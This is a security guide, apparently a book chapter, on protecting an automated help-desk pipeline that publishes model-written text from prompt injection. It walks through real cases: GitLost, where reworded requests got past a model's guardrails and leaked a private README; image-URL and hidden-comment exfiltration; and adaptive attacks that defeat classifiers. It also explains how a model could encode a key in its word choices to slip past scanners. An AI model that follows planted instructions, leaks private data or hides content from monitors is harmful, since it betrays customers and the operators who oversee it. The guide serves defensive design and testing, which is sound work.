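Removing the delete function isn't enough to satisfy the rule on deletion, because the original tool could still erase most of a page if the model supplied a single sentence as the new text. In the redesigned tool, code inserts the paragraph into the existing page and checks that nothing else has changed. The code should also mark the paragraph as untrusted, so that a later run doesn't treat a caller's claim as the company's own statement.

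Code can insert official phone numbers and payment links so that the model can't change them. For example, it can fill in the billing number on a page template from the company's directory. A hijacked model could still write a paragraph claiming that this number is out of date and giving another one. The fixed field makes the false claim easier to detect, since any other phone number on the page is suspicious, but the code still needs to check the paragraph before it is published.

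David C's standard assumes that the attacker can use a tool directly. By that standard, the redesigned version lets a caller submit one paragraph for one how-to page, and an employee can remove it by restoring the page's old version. Many companies already accept that level of risk when they let customers comment on their pages, though a comment doesn't appear to come from the company.

### Common failures and their traces in the logs

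These rules work only if an attacker can't get around the code that applies them. In the Cline case, a job with few permissions shared a cache with one that could publish software. GitHub's specification addresses this by giving each trust level its own cache. A more trusted run can't load data that a less trusted run wrote, though the reverse is allowed.

A login with too many permissions causes a different problem. Even if the code limits edits to one page, someone who obtains the login can bypass the code and edit the website directly, so the website itself has to restrict the login to the how-to section. The third common mistake is letting the model choose which page to write to, often because a developer wants one tool to handle every page.

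| Failure | What to look for in the logs | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Shared cache | The publishing job loads a file that the transcript job created | Separate caches for the two jobs |
| Login with too much access | A write outside the how-to section, or one with no matching request from the pipeline | A login that the website limits to one section |
| Destination chosen by the model | A page that doesn't match the ticket's category, or tickets in unrelated categories changing the same page | Code that takes the page from the category |

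To make these comparisons, the operator should log the transcript's identifier, the model's original request, the result of each check, the login used, and the page before and after the edit. Without the identifier, an investigator can't find the transcript or test which sentence in it led to the edit.

Refused requests are especially useful for detecting attacks. GitHub's specification assigns separate error codes to requests that exceed a cap and requests that name a forbidden repository. At the help desk, one refusal may be the model's mistake, but a series of refusals after calls from the same customer suggests that someone is adjusting a payload. The code should alert an employee to such a series.

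The help desk should also store its log where the pipeline's login can add entries but can't change or delete them. Otherwise, a hijacked run could remove the evidence of what it did. Wang and colleagues found that researchers rarely report whether an agent's records are protected against tampering.

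## Checking text that will be published unread

The redesigned tool still lets a hijacked model put a paragraph on a how-to page. An editor would have judged whether that paragraph was fit to publish. Ordinary code can't make that judgment, but an operator can list the ways a published text can do harm and look for a check for each.

### Harms in the text itself

The paragraph could contain private data that anyone could copy, such as the caller's address or a detail from any other record the operator gave the model.

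Links can take customers to a fraudulent payment page, and images can leak data through their addresses without a click. In December 2023, the security company PromptArmor demonstrated such a leak on Writer.com, a writing assistant for businesses. When a user asked the assistant to summarise a web page, hidden text on the page made it add an image to its answer whose address contained text from the user's private document. When the user's browser requested the image, it sent that text to the attacker's server.

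Text can also contain active markup, which software acts on instead of displaying. If the help desk's website inserted the model's text unchanged, a payload could run a script in every visitor's browser, an attack called cross-site scripting. Microsoft's *Securing CI/CD in an agentic world* (2026) reports an attempt of this kind through an automated job that sorts new issues in a public GitHub repository. Some ordinary-looking text is active too. On GitHub, an @ sign before a username notifies that person, and "fixes" before an issue number links the text to that issue.

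False or abusive statements can do harm even in plain text with no markup. They do more damage on a help page than in a customer's comment because the help page is published in the company's name.

A published page can also carry instructions aimed at other models, such as a customer's assistant or the company's own chatbot. These instructions may be invisible to people. One of the injection attempts that Microsoft found was in a hidden HTML comment. According to Dataconomy's *Attackers used AI prompts to silently exfiltrate code from GitHub repositories* (2025), the researcher Omer Mayraz used such comments in the description of a proposed code change to make GitHub's Copilot Chat leak source code and secrets from private repositories. GitHub has since patched the flaw.

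### GitLost

GitHub Agentic Workflows stages every write, yet the company Noma Security still extracted private data from it in a test. *GitLost* (Levi, Noma Security, 6 July 2026) describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue. The agent processed the issue's title and body, could read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones, and could reply with a comment.

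Noma's researchers opened an issue in a public repository and made it look like a request from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. An automated job assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README, a file that describes a project, from one public and one private repository and posted both in a comment on the issue, where anyone could read them. The attack also worked with other triggers.

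The model's built-in guardrails blocked the request at first, but Levi tried variations until a small change in wording got past them. Levi doesn't say how many attempts it took. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) notes that all the repositories belonged to Noma, so the test exposed no other organisation's data.

The table compares the attack with the layers in GitHub's design.

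| Layer | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|
| Agent without write access | Held, but the attack didn't need to change any code |
| Format check and cap on comments | No obstacle, since one valid comment was enough |
| Comment goes to the issue that started the run | No obstacle, since the attacker had opened that issue |
| Firewall and link filter | No obstacle, since the agent used its permitted GitHub access and the comment needed no link |
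| The model's own guardrails | Failed after the change of wording |
| Second model that screens the output | On by default; if it ran, it let the comment through |
| Limits on what the agent can read | Too loose, because the workflow had access to a private repository |

Staging the write didn't help, because the workflow's author had allowed both the operation and the destination, and only the words were harmful. Limiting the destination even helped the attacker, who knew exactly where the private text would appear. The redesigned update_article has the same weakness. If the operator adds the customer's account record to the model's input, a hijacked model can put that record into its one permitted paragraph.

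Levi presents GitLost as a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product. GitHub (2026) had opened the product as a public preview on 11 June and advertised "layered safeguards", including read-only permissions and validation of outputs. A customer could reasonably have expected those safeguards to stop a stranger from using an issue to publish a private file.

Expert Insights instead blames a workflow with too many permissions and a guardrail that an attacker could bypass with the right wording. GitHub's *Cross-Repository Operations* supports the point about permissions. By default, the agent's tools can read only the current repository and public ones, so someone must have given this workflow extra access. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (November 2026) also notes that the service's protections depend on how developers configure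 each workflow.

The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* reports that the flaw has no code fix and that Noma instead proposed a warning in the documentation, which GitHub had not added. Although code can't make the model immune to the payload, it can block a run that has read private data from posting in public. GitHub could enforce this rule without evaluating the text, because it knows which repositories are private.

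The October 2026 version of GitHub's specification for staged writes includes a rule of this kind. It lists the exposure of private data in public places as a threat and blocks it by default. Developers can opt out, except in strict mode. But the specification describes the default as a protection for "private workflows", and the GitLost workflow responded to an issue in a public repository, so it isn't clear that the default would have stopped the leak.

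Both readings are partly right, because the workflow's author combined private access with public comments and the product allowed it. Noma's test doesn't show how many organisations have made the same choice.

### Keeping private data out of the run

The most reliable protection against a leak is to keep the data away from the model. In GitLost, the author could have restricted the agent's reading tools to the current repository, using a setting that GitHub documents. The agent then couldn't have read the private file, however the payload was worded.

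The help desk can do the same by leaving out the customer's account record and any transcripts of other customers' calls. It can't leave out the current transcript, which may contain an address or an account number. Before the model processes the transcript, separate code can look up the caller's record and replace every matching name and number with a placeholder. This is less reliable than leaving out a whole record, because a caller may mention a daughter's illness or a neighbour's debts, and the code has no list to match those against.

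### Fixed fields and how much they can carry

If the model has to process private data, fixed fields limit how much of it a hijack can reveal. A yes-or-no answer carries one bit, and a field with *n* permitted values carries at most log₂ *n* bits, so a field with eight values carries

log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

Suppose the operator leaves a 128-bit encryption key in the model's input. At three bits per entry, an attacker needs at least 43 entries (128 ÷ 3 ≈ 42.7) to get the whole key. Each hijacked run would have to reveal a different part, and the attacker would have to record the entries in order. If the help desk allowed two automatic changes per page per day, this would take 22 days on a single page. One free-text paragraph can hold the whole key as 32 letters and digits.

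| What the model can write | Most it can carry per entry | Entries needed for a 128-bit key |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 bit | 128 |
| One field with 8 values | 3 bits | 43 |
| Five fields with 8 values each | 15 bits | 9 |
| A free paragraph | More than 128 bits | 1 |

The calculation has to include everything an outsider can observe. If the model can also choose to make no entry, the single field has nine possible outcomes instead of eight, and 41 runs are enough. The time of publication could carry a little more information. Any fields an operator adds for convenience also add capacity, as the third row shows.

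A small capacity protects long secrets much better than short ones. A customer's medical condition might be one of eight values, so a single entry would reveal it. A single false entry can also do damage, for instance if one of the permitted values is "payments are down".

Templates have the same advantages, as long as the model only chooses among sentences that employees wrote. A template with an open space for "further details" loses these advantages, because the model can write anything there.

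### Removing markup, links and images

Escaping makes active markup harmless by replacing the characters that make it active. In HTML, it replaces the opening bracket of a tag with a sequence that browsers display as a bracket, so a visitor sees the text of a script but the browser doesn't run it. The same replacement makes a hidden comment visible. Escaping is very reliable because the code treats all text the same way and doesn't need to recognise an attack.

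The escaping has to suit the place where the text will appear. Many websites convert Markdown, a simple formatting notation, to HTML. If the help desk escapes HTML first and converts Markdown afterwards, an image written in Markdown will still become a real image. It is safest to treat the model's output as plain text throughout and let the page template supply all the formatting. On platforms such as GitHub, the code also has to disable usernames and other words that start an action. GitHub does this to text sent to the agent by marking such words as literal text.

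The simplest rule is to remove all links and images. If a page needs links, the code can allow only addresses whose domains are on an approved list. It should extract the domain from each address and compare it exactly, since an attacker can put a trusted company's name elsewhere in the address. An approved domain can still be unsafe if attackers can post there. GitHub's list includes its own domains by default, and anyone with an account can create a page on one of them. Approving a few complete addresses instead of whole domains, such as the company's own payment page, avoids this problem.

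ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode is a current example of blocking routes by which data could leave a system. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes this optional setting, which reached business plans in February and personal accounts in June. It turns off live web access, images in answers, file downloads and several other features. ChatGPT can still use cached web pages, but no live request leaves OpenAI's network. OpenAI calls the restrictions deterministic, meaning that they apply whatever the model outputs.

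Prompt injections can still reach the model in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode. Privacy Guides' *ChatGPT Adds Lockdown Mode for Protection Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) quotes OpenAI's warning that a cached page can contain one. The injection could make ChatGPT give a false answer. Administrators of business accounts can also allow particular apps, and any app with network access may give an attacker another route. OpenAI says most users don't need the setting, and many would miss the features it removes.

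The approach suits ChatGPT because the answer goes to a user who is entitled to the private data in it. The help desk can't block its main route for leaks this way, because its purpose is to publish the model's text. Removing links protects its readers from fraudulent sites and hidden image requests, but an account number in plain text would still reach the public.

### Scanning for secrets and personal data

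A scanner searches finished text for content that shouldn't be published. It works best when it has the exact value to search for, such as a password in the company's own systems. It can also look for patterns, since many access keys start with the same letters and card numbers have a fixed length and a check digit. In its specification, GitHub rates masking known secrets as highly effective but pattern-based detection as only medium, because new formats can evade it. An attacker can also try to evade detection by asking for a key with its characters reversed or spelled out as words.

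Personal data is harder to find. Email addresses have a recognisable form, but "the woman at number 12 who is behind on her payments" may identify a customer to her neighbours without naming her. In GitLost, the leaked file was an ordinary project description, so a scanner that looked for passwords could have worked perfectly without flagging it.

The operator can also compare the draft with the private material. For example, code could reject any comment that shares eight consecutive words with a private file. That would probably have caught GitLost, where the agent posted the file's contents. It wouldn't catch a paraphrase or a translation, and checking for shorter matches would produce too many false alarms. A determined attacker could even hide a key in normal prose. If a paragraph has 43 places where the model can choose among eight harmless wordings, those choices can encode a 128-bit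 key without printing any of its characters. A current model might make mistakes in such an encoding, but no scanner for copied text would detect it.

At the help desk, comparing the text with the customer's record works best for exact values, such as the account number and street. The checking code needs access to that record, but the model doesn't. A refusal can also reveal what is in the record. Someone who suspects that a customer lives on a certain street could try to get the street published in a run about that customer, and take its absence as a sign that the guess was right. The help desk can avoid this by rejecting every street address, whether or not it matches the record.

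### A second model as judge

A list of banned words will catch an obscenity but not a polite accusation that a competitor steals from its customers. A second model can check for faults like this, which have no fixed wording, and for instructions aimed at other models.

The model that screens GitHub's staged writes is such a judge. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it returns separate true-or-false verdicts for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious code. If any verdict is true, GitHub blocks the outputs. It also blocks them if the screening breaks down, so an attacker can't get text past the screening by crashing it.

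By default, the judge runs on the same AI engine as the agent, so wording that misleads one may well mislead the other, even though their instructions differ. Developers can choose another engine or add conventional scanners. They can also tell the judge what else to look for, which matters because GitHub's definition of a leaked secret covers keys, tokens, passwords and credentials but not confidential project descriptions.

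An adaptive attacker can search for text that the judge accepts, so this check should come after the checks that work the same way on every text. A judge can reduce how many bad paragraphs get through, but an operator shouldn't give the agent private data on the assumption that the judge will catch a leak.

### Checking claims against the transcript

None of these checks establishes that a statement is true. Code or another model can compare each claim in the draft with the transcript and reject any claim that the transcript doesn't support. This helps catch claims the model made up, such as a mention of a refund when nobody on the call discussed refunds.

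This check fails when the attacker supplied the transcript. If a caller gives a false billing number and the draft repeats it, the check finds the number in the transcript and the code publishes the draft. In Gibney's email test, the false amount of €46,200 was also in the text the model received, so a search for that amount would have found it.

Making the check stricter doesn't help. If the operator requires the claim to appear twice, the caller can repeat it. Requiring an exact quotation favours an attacker who prepared a clear sentence over an honest customer who rambles. The check may even reject a correct draft and pass a false one, for instance if the model copies the company's real number from the current help page and the caller never mentioned it.

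A useful comparison needs a source that the caller can't write to. The pipeline can check a phone number against the company's directory, a menu name against the current version of the product, and a report that payments are failing against the payment system's own monitoring. Code can make many of these comparisons without a model if the claim is in a separate field.

If the company has no record to check a claim against, the operator can wait until several customers report the same thing, as with the standard notice about the reset button. The page could also attribute the claim, as in "a customer reported that the reset button is missing". Attribution keeps the sentence accurate even if the customer was wrong, but it wouldn't make a fraudulent phone number any safer to publish.

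### The help desk's publishing checklist

The checklist is for pipelines in which the model either chooses from a fixed list or writes one paragraph for a how-to page. The code runs the checks in this order.

| Check | What the code does | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Private data in the input | Leaves out account records and other calls; replaces the caller's known details with placeholders | Details about other people, and anything a caller describes in unusual words |
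| Fixed fields | Accepts only values on the list and inserts them into sentences an employee wrote | A wrong choice from the list; very short secrets |
| Markup | Treats the output as plain text and escapes it for the web page | Harmful statements in ordinary words |
| Links, images and contact details | Sends any paragraph that contains one to the editor | A phone number disguised in words; bad advice such as "ignore letters about unpaid bills" |
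| Secrets and personal data | Searches for known values, common patterns and street addresses | Paraphrases, encoded data and descriptions that identify someone without a name |
| Facts | Compares menu names and similar details with company records | Claims that the company has no record of, and claims buried in free text |
| Second model | Looks for abuse, accusations and instructions to other models | Plausible falsehoods and text written to get past it |

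Using fixed fields instead of a free paragraph avoids most of the later problems. If a caller invents a believable procedure with no link or number in it, a free paragraph describing that procedure could pass every check. If following a false procedure could cost a customer money, the paragraph should go to the editor even when it passes.

When a check fails, the code should keep the existing paragraph and put the draft in the editor's queue. It shouldn't keep rerunning the model until a draft passes, because each attempt would give a hijacked model another chance to get past the check. The reason for the failure also has to stay private. According to GitHub's specification, an error message can expose private data in a public log, and a message that quotes a rejected account number would publish what the check had caught.

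## How far model training and injection detectors can be trusted

The publishing checks deal with text that a hijacked model may already have written. Several other kinds of defence aim to make hijacks rarer by lowering the share of payloads that succeed, which the earlier arithmetic assumed was 2%. Unlike fixed fields or staged writes, these defences don't limit what a hijacked model can do. Their value depends on how low that share goes and whether it stays low once an attacker tries to get around them.

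### Training the model and marking the text

Model developers train their models to rank instructions by source. In OpenAI's scheme, the application developer's instructions outrank the user's, and the model shouldn't follow commands in third-party text that go beyond what the user asked for.

The usual method is adversarial training, in which the developer plants payloads in practice tasks and adjusts the model according to what it does. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, give a typical reward for one practice run:

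r = U × (1 − A),

where U is 1 if the model completes the user's task and A is 1 if it carries out the attacker's. The model earns the reward only by doing its job and ignoring the payload. A hijacked run scores 0, but so does a run in which the model meets something suspicious and gives up. The score doesn't tell the two failures apart, which may be why this training can make a model worse at ordinary work.

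OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) introduces a model that automates the attacker's side of this training, searching for weaknesses so that the company can fix them before release. GPT-Red trains alongside the models it attacks, which are rewarded for resisting while still finishing their tasks, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an AI-run vending machine in its office. After practising in simulation, GPT-Red got the live system to cut a price to $0.50 and cancel another customer's order.

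An operator who can't retrain a model can mark the untrusted text instead. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Microsoft does this with a technique called spotlighting. A related technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the trusted instructions after the untrusted text. Both take little effort, but they only add tokens to the same sequence as the untrusted text, and labelled tags helped only modestly in Pandey and Bhujang's test on security logs.

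### Classifiers and checks on the tool call

A classifier is a separate, often small model that labels text as safe or unsafe before the main model processes it. At the help desk, it would scan each transcript and hold back any it flagged. Developers typically train classifiers on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known attacks, so the classifiers work best on payloads that resemble those attacks and would probably miss a plain false statement.

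In *AttriGuard*, He, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built and tested a system of the same name that examines the proposed action instead of the text. It checks whether the model would still make the same tool call if the untrusted text were less able to act as instructions. This resembles the test of deleting a suspect sentence and rerunning the model, except that nobody has to know which sentence is suspect.

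Suppose a caller to version 2 of the help desk asks about the reset button and slips in an order to rewrite the billing page. The model proposes an edit to the billing page. Before running it, AttriGuard does the following:

1. It prepares several versions of the transcript, from lightly to heavily rewritten, that keep the information but weaken anything that works as a command.
2. It runs the model again on these versions. If the task has several steps, it replays the original steps up to this point, so that any difference comes from the rewriting and not from an earlier change of plan.
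3. It looks for the same tool call in the new runs. The comparison goes by meaning, because a model rarely produces identical text twice, but it still has to catch a changed recipient or amount.
4. It allows the call if it survives and blocks it if it doesn't.

The order to change the billing page should no longer work as an instruction in the rewritten transcripts, so the edit should disappear. But if the caller falsely says that the billing number has changed, the rewriting would probably preserve the claim as useful information, and the edit would remain.

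He, Zhu and colleagues exclude two situations similar to the help desk's. The first is an attack that works only through the model's text, with no tool call. This includes the page of notices, because ordinary code publishes whatever the model writes there. The second is a task in which the user lets untrusted content fully determine the critical action or value. An operator who tells a model to correct phone numbers from what callers say has very nearly done this.

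### What happens when the attacker adapts

The most damaging evidence against these defences comes from *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. They attacked 12 published defences, two of which mainly target jailbreaks, using a method suited to each. Their automated attacks generated payloads, scored the results and revised the best attempts. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break defences by hand. Attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences, although the original papers had mostly reported success rates near zero.

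Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching allowed as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, did no better, allowing 2% of the fixed attacks and 96% of the adaptive ones. Three of four classifiers let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Combining several classifiers didn't solve the problem either.

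MELON, an earlier defence related to AttriGuard, runs the model a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and treats a tool call that appears in both runs as a sign of injection. An attack on MELON succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 95% when the attacker did, by finding payloads that took effect only in the run with the user's real request.

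These attackers had advantages that a help-desk caller lacks. Nasr and colleagues assumed ample computing power, and in the classifier tests the attack received the classifier's confidence score after each attempt. A caller sees only whether the page changed. But people also succeeded, sometimes with limited feedback. Human participants together broke every scenario in a subset where the automated search broke 69%.

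AttriGuard held up better in a similar test. Fixed attacks never succeeded on any of four models, and an adaptive attacker with full knowledge of the defence succeeded in 6.6% of cases on Google's Gemini 2.5. The other defences in that comparison allowed 29.5% to 82.0%. AttriGuard roughly doubled the number of tokens the agent used and reduced its usefulness on ordinary tasks by about 3%. Like the near-zero figures for the 12 defences, these results come from the defence's own designers. He, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing proves AttriGuard secure.

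### LivePI and the role given to a stranger's text

Most of these tests use simulated tools. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) instead installed the OpenClaw agent on a real server with working test accounts for email and chat, and a small cryptocurrency wallet. They ran 169 attacks through seven routes, including emails, files and group chats, with five models from early 2026. The payloads came from fixed templates. Overall, the attacks succeeded between 10.7% and 29.6% of the time, depending on the model.

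All 15 group-chat attacks succeeded on every model. They made up most of the successes against the model with the lowest overall rate, 15 of about 18. Email attacks succeeded much less often, from 2% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 to 20% against GPT-5.3-Codex, according to Wizwand's *Indirect Prompt Injection on LivePI Email (n=50)* (2026), a page that collects benchmark results.

Zhao and colleagues found that the agent trusted unverified participants in a shared chat too readily. They also point out that the surrounding software may pass outside text to the model in a role the model takes instructions from. Training a model to rank sources can't help if the code presents a stranger as the user. The help desk's developer should therefore check which role the code gives the transcript, especially for support chats, where the customer's messages look like a user's.

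Zhao and colleagues then added a filter on incoming text and a check before each tool call that could allow it, block it or send it to a person. With GPT-5.3-Codex, these stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded and interrupted 1% of 899 harmless tool calls. They built the defence for these tests and warn against reading it as a general guarantee. Part of its success depends on a human reviewer, whom an unreviewed pipeline doesn't have.

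### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

A developer may advertise that a model was trained on thousands of successful attacks. In November 2026, He, Wang and colleagues tested whether a larger collection of attacks gives a better defence. They ran two automated attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks, then trained the models on the attacks each tool had found. Against Qwen3-4B, PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the tasks and collected 7,132 working payloads, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and collected 4,282.

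They then attacked the trained models with three methods that neither collection contained, using 40 tasks, and recorded the worst result for each model.

| Model and training method | Tasks hijacked after training on RL-Hammer's attacks | Tasks hijacked after training on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 of 40 | 19 of 40 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
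| Llama-8B, copying correct behaviour | 6 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| Qwen3-4B, copying correct behaviour | 6 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

The larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four settings, but only the first gap is large. The others are only one or two tasks, which chance could easily produce. The tasks were also unusually hard to defend. Zorz (2026) explains in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands* that the team chose them because simple attacks had already broken them on an unprotected model. The comparison is between two collections, so it doesn't show that adversarial training made the models worse than no training.

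The proposed explanation is that the tools kept finding the same method of attack. Once a tool finds a method that works, it can earn its reward by rewording it for each task, so the model trains against that one method thousands of times. He, Wang and colleagues sorted the payloads by method and found that both collections soon stopped adding new ones. When they rewarded an attack tool for finding new methods and also changed the defensive training, adaptive attacks succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks. The explanation fits these results, but they don't prove it, because the sorting relied on a language model's judgment. A buyer can still ask a vendor how many different methods its thousands of attacks represent.

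Training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Llama-8B completed from 40% to between 15% and 30%, depending on the method and the collection. A help desk using such a model would have fewer hijacks but many more bad drafts.

### The developers' own figures

Large commercial models do far better than these small ones. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that its new flagship model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%. The model's 99.99% score for "instruction hierarchy" concerns users who try to override the developer, so it is weak evidence about a transcript pipeline. GPT-6 Sol, another model in the family, appears to be weaker. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) attributes that score to OpenAI, and it would mean that Sol fails about 14 times as often as Astra.

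Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes the results Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 5 on a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection, the biggest security flaw* gives the browser results. VentureBeat reported a test of the older Opus 4.8 with an adaptive attacker. A dash in the table marks a condition that these accounts don't give.

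| Model and test | Tries | Did the attacker adapt? | Extra safeguards | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, indirect injection | Average per query | Automated tests based on GPT-Red, which revises its attempts | – | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | – | – | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | Up to 15 | – | – | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | – | – | Off | 3.7% |
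| Claude Opus 5, browser | – | – | On | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | Yes | Off | 7.03% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 1 | Yes | On | 2.09% |

OpenAI used GPT-Red both to train Astra and to test it, so the result may overstate Astra's resistance to injection. The choice of test made a large difference for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That model failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, but attackers on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded against it 20% of the time within 15 attempts.

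The browser result of 0% covers 129 scenarios and holds only with Anthropic's Auto Mode, which scans incoming text and separately blocks dangerous actions. An operator who calls the model from their own pipeline may not get these safeguards. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is also compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%. Model rankings change between tests. Without the safeguards, the smaller Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the browser, at 0.93%, but worse on the Gray Swan benchmark.

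### Why one try and a hundred tries give different answers

A vendor could truthfully report different attack success rates for the same model, depending on how many attempts it counts. A one-try rate is the chance that a single payload works, and a hundred-try rate is the chance that at least one of a hundred does. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that in a Gray Swan test of Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

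An operator can't use the earlier formula for independent attempts to convert the success rate for one number of attempts into the rate for another. From a one-attempt rate of 4.7%, the formula gives 38% for ten attempts and 99% for a hundred, but the measured rate for a hundred was 63%. A likely reason is that a benchmark averages over many targets, some of which are compromised within a few attempts while others resist many. The help desk is a single target, and its operator doesn't know which kind it is. The earlier estimate of 64% for 50 attempts could therefore be too high or too low.

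More attempts can also change which model looks safest. Cisco tested 15 commercial models with single prompts and with longer conversations, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026). The attack success rate for GPT-5.4 rose from a few per cent with single prompts to nearly 25% in conversations, while Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had a fairly high rate for single prompts but the lowest of all the models in conversations. The attacker typed directly to the model in these tests, so the percentages don't apply to payloads in documents.

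The success of prompt injection depends as much on the setting as on the number of attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. VentureBeat reported that when the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and by the 200th attempt the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Is stopping 95% of attacks a failing grade?

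Willison is deeply suspicious of "guardrail" products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because in web security 95% is "very much a failing grade". An attacker can keep trying. If each payload sent to the help desk has a 5% chance of getting past the detector, and attempts are independent, an attacker has a better than even chance of getting at least one through in 14 attempts and a 92% chance in 50.

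The developers' argument is about the total harm from all attackers. At the assumed rate of one hostile transcript in 1,000, the help desk receives about 180 payloads a year. If 5% succeed, there are nine hijacks a year. At 0.2%, the success rate for a single attempt against Opus 5, there is about one every three years, so far fewer customers pay a fraudster. Persistent attackers also have to work harder. At 0.2%, 50 independent attempts give about a 10% chance of at least one success, and it takes 500 to reach 63%. An attacker who has to make 500 phone calls may well give up, but one who submits tickets with a script won't.

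Developers don't claim to have solved prompt injection. According to The Decoder, OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that it may never be solved. Anthropic measured a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker, and PYMNTS describes even that rate as a meaningful risk.

Both calculations assume a fixed rate, but MetaSecAlign's jump from 2% to 96% shows that the rate can change. The 0.2% may also not apply to the help desk. OpenAI's indirect tests, for instance, count instructions that pull an agent away from the user's request, but a false billing number looks like part of the pipeline's normal work.

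For an unreviewed pipeline, Willison's standard is safer to design by, because nobody downstream will catch the failures and the operator can't know in advance how often a determined caller will succeed. The developers are probably right that lower attack success rates prevent real losses, and an operator choosing between two equally capable models should take the more robust one.

### What the defences can do without a reviewer

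Nasr and colleagues call classifiers "useful—but limited", since they stop some crude and opportunistic attacks. Many of the payloads Google found on the public web were like this. A help desk that filters them out has fewer hijacks to clean up and can give more attention to the remaining attempts.

When a classifier flags a transcript in a pipeline that runs without human review, the code should always leave the help page unchanged and put the transcript in the editor's queue. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless transcripts, that adds five a day to the 40 drafts the editor already reads. With one hostile transcript every two days, the editor would see about ten false alarms for each real attack, even if the classifier caught every attack. A stricter setting would catch more attacks but also flag more harmless transcripts, which could soon bring back the workload that made the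 company want to drop the editor.

The code should apply the same limits to a transcript that passes the classifier as to any other, because a successful adaptive attack is one that the classifier passes. A model upgrade shouldn't loosen those limits either. If the help desk moves from a model with a 2% attack success rate to one with 0.2%, it can expect fewer false paragraphs on its how-to pages, but the improvement doesn't justify giving the model access to the billing page.

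## Testing before release and watching afterwards

The operator still has to decide whether to release version 2, with its redesigned tool and publishing checks. The operator can't rely on vendors' figures for this because they come from other tasks, so someone has to attack the pipeline itself before release. Any test will miss some attacks, so the operator also needs a way to notice them early and limit the damage.

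### A copy with harmless stand-ins

The first step is to build a copy of the pipeline with the same model, instructions, code and checks. In the copy, update_article writes to a test website that only the testers can open. The test website should restrict the pipeline's login exactly as the real one does, because if it accepted every request, the testers couldn't tell whether the login had too many permissions. The copy also needs its own logins and cache, and invented customer records.

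In LivePI, Zhao and colleagues used test accounts on real services because a pure simulation can miss failures that depend on saved files, login procedures or the real effects of a tool.

Test transcripts should look like ordinary ones. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns that models may change their behaviour during an evaluation. A subject line such as "injection test 14" could reveal the test to the model and make the pipeline look safer than it is.

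Before involving the model, the tester should send the worst possible requests straight to the code that carries out the writes, including an edit to the billing page, a second change from the same transcript and a paragraph that contains a script. This test applies David C's standard, since it assumes the attacker already controls the model. It also takes little effort, because ordinary code gives the same result every time. Any forbidden request that gets through is a bug to fix before release, however well the model resists injection.

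### Test transcripts for every field

The inventory lists nine parts of a transcript that an outsider can write or tamper with. For each part, the tester prepares a command, a false fact and a piece of misleading emphasis, which makes 27 combinations. The tester can drop the few that make no sense, such as emphasis in a caller's name. To test speech, the tester should phone the help desk's test line and say the payload aloud, because typing it into the transcript would bypass the speech recogniser and the speaker labels.

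Each test transcript with a payload needs an otherwise identical copy without it. The test set should also include ordinary calls that report real changes to the product. Without them, a pipeline that never published anything would get a perfect score.

The tester should report the results for each field separately. In LivePI, GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5 had almost the same overall attack success rate, at 27.2% and 27.8%. But email attacks succeeded 20% of the time against GPT-5.3-Codex and 6% against GLM-5, while attacks in local documents succeeded 34% and 50%, respectively. A company that mostly processes forwarded emails would learn very little from the totals.

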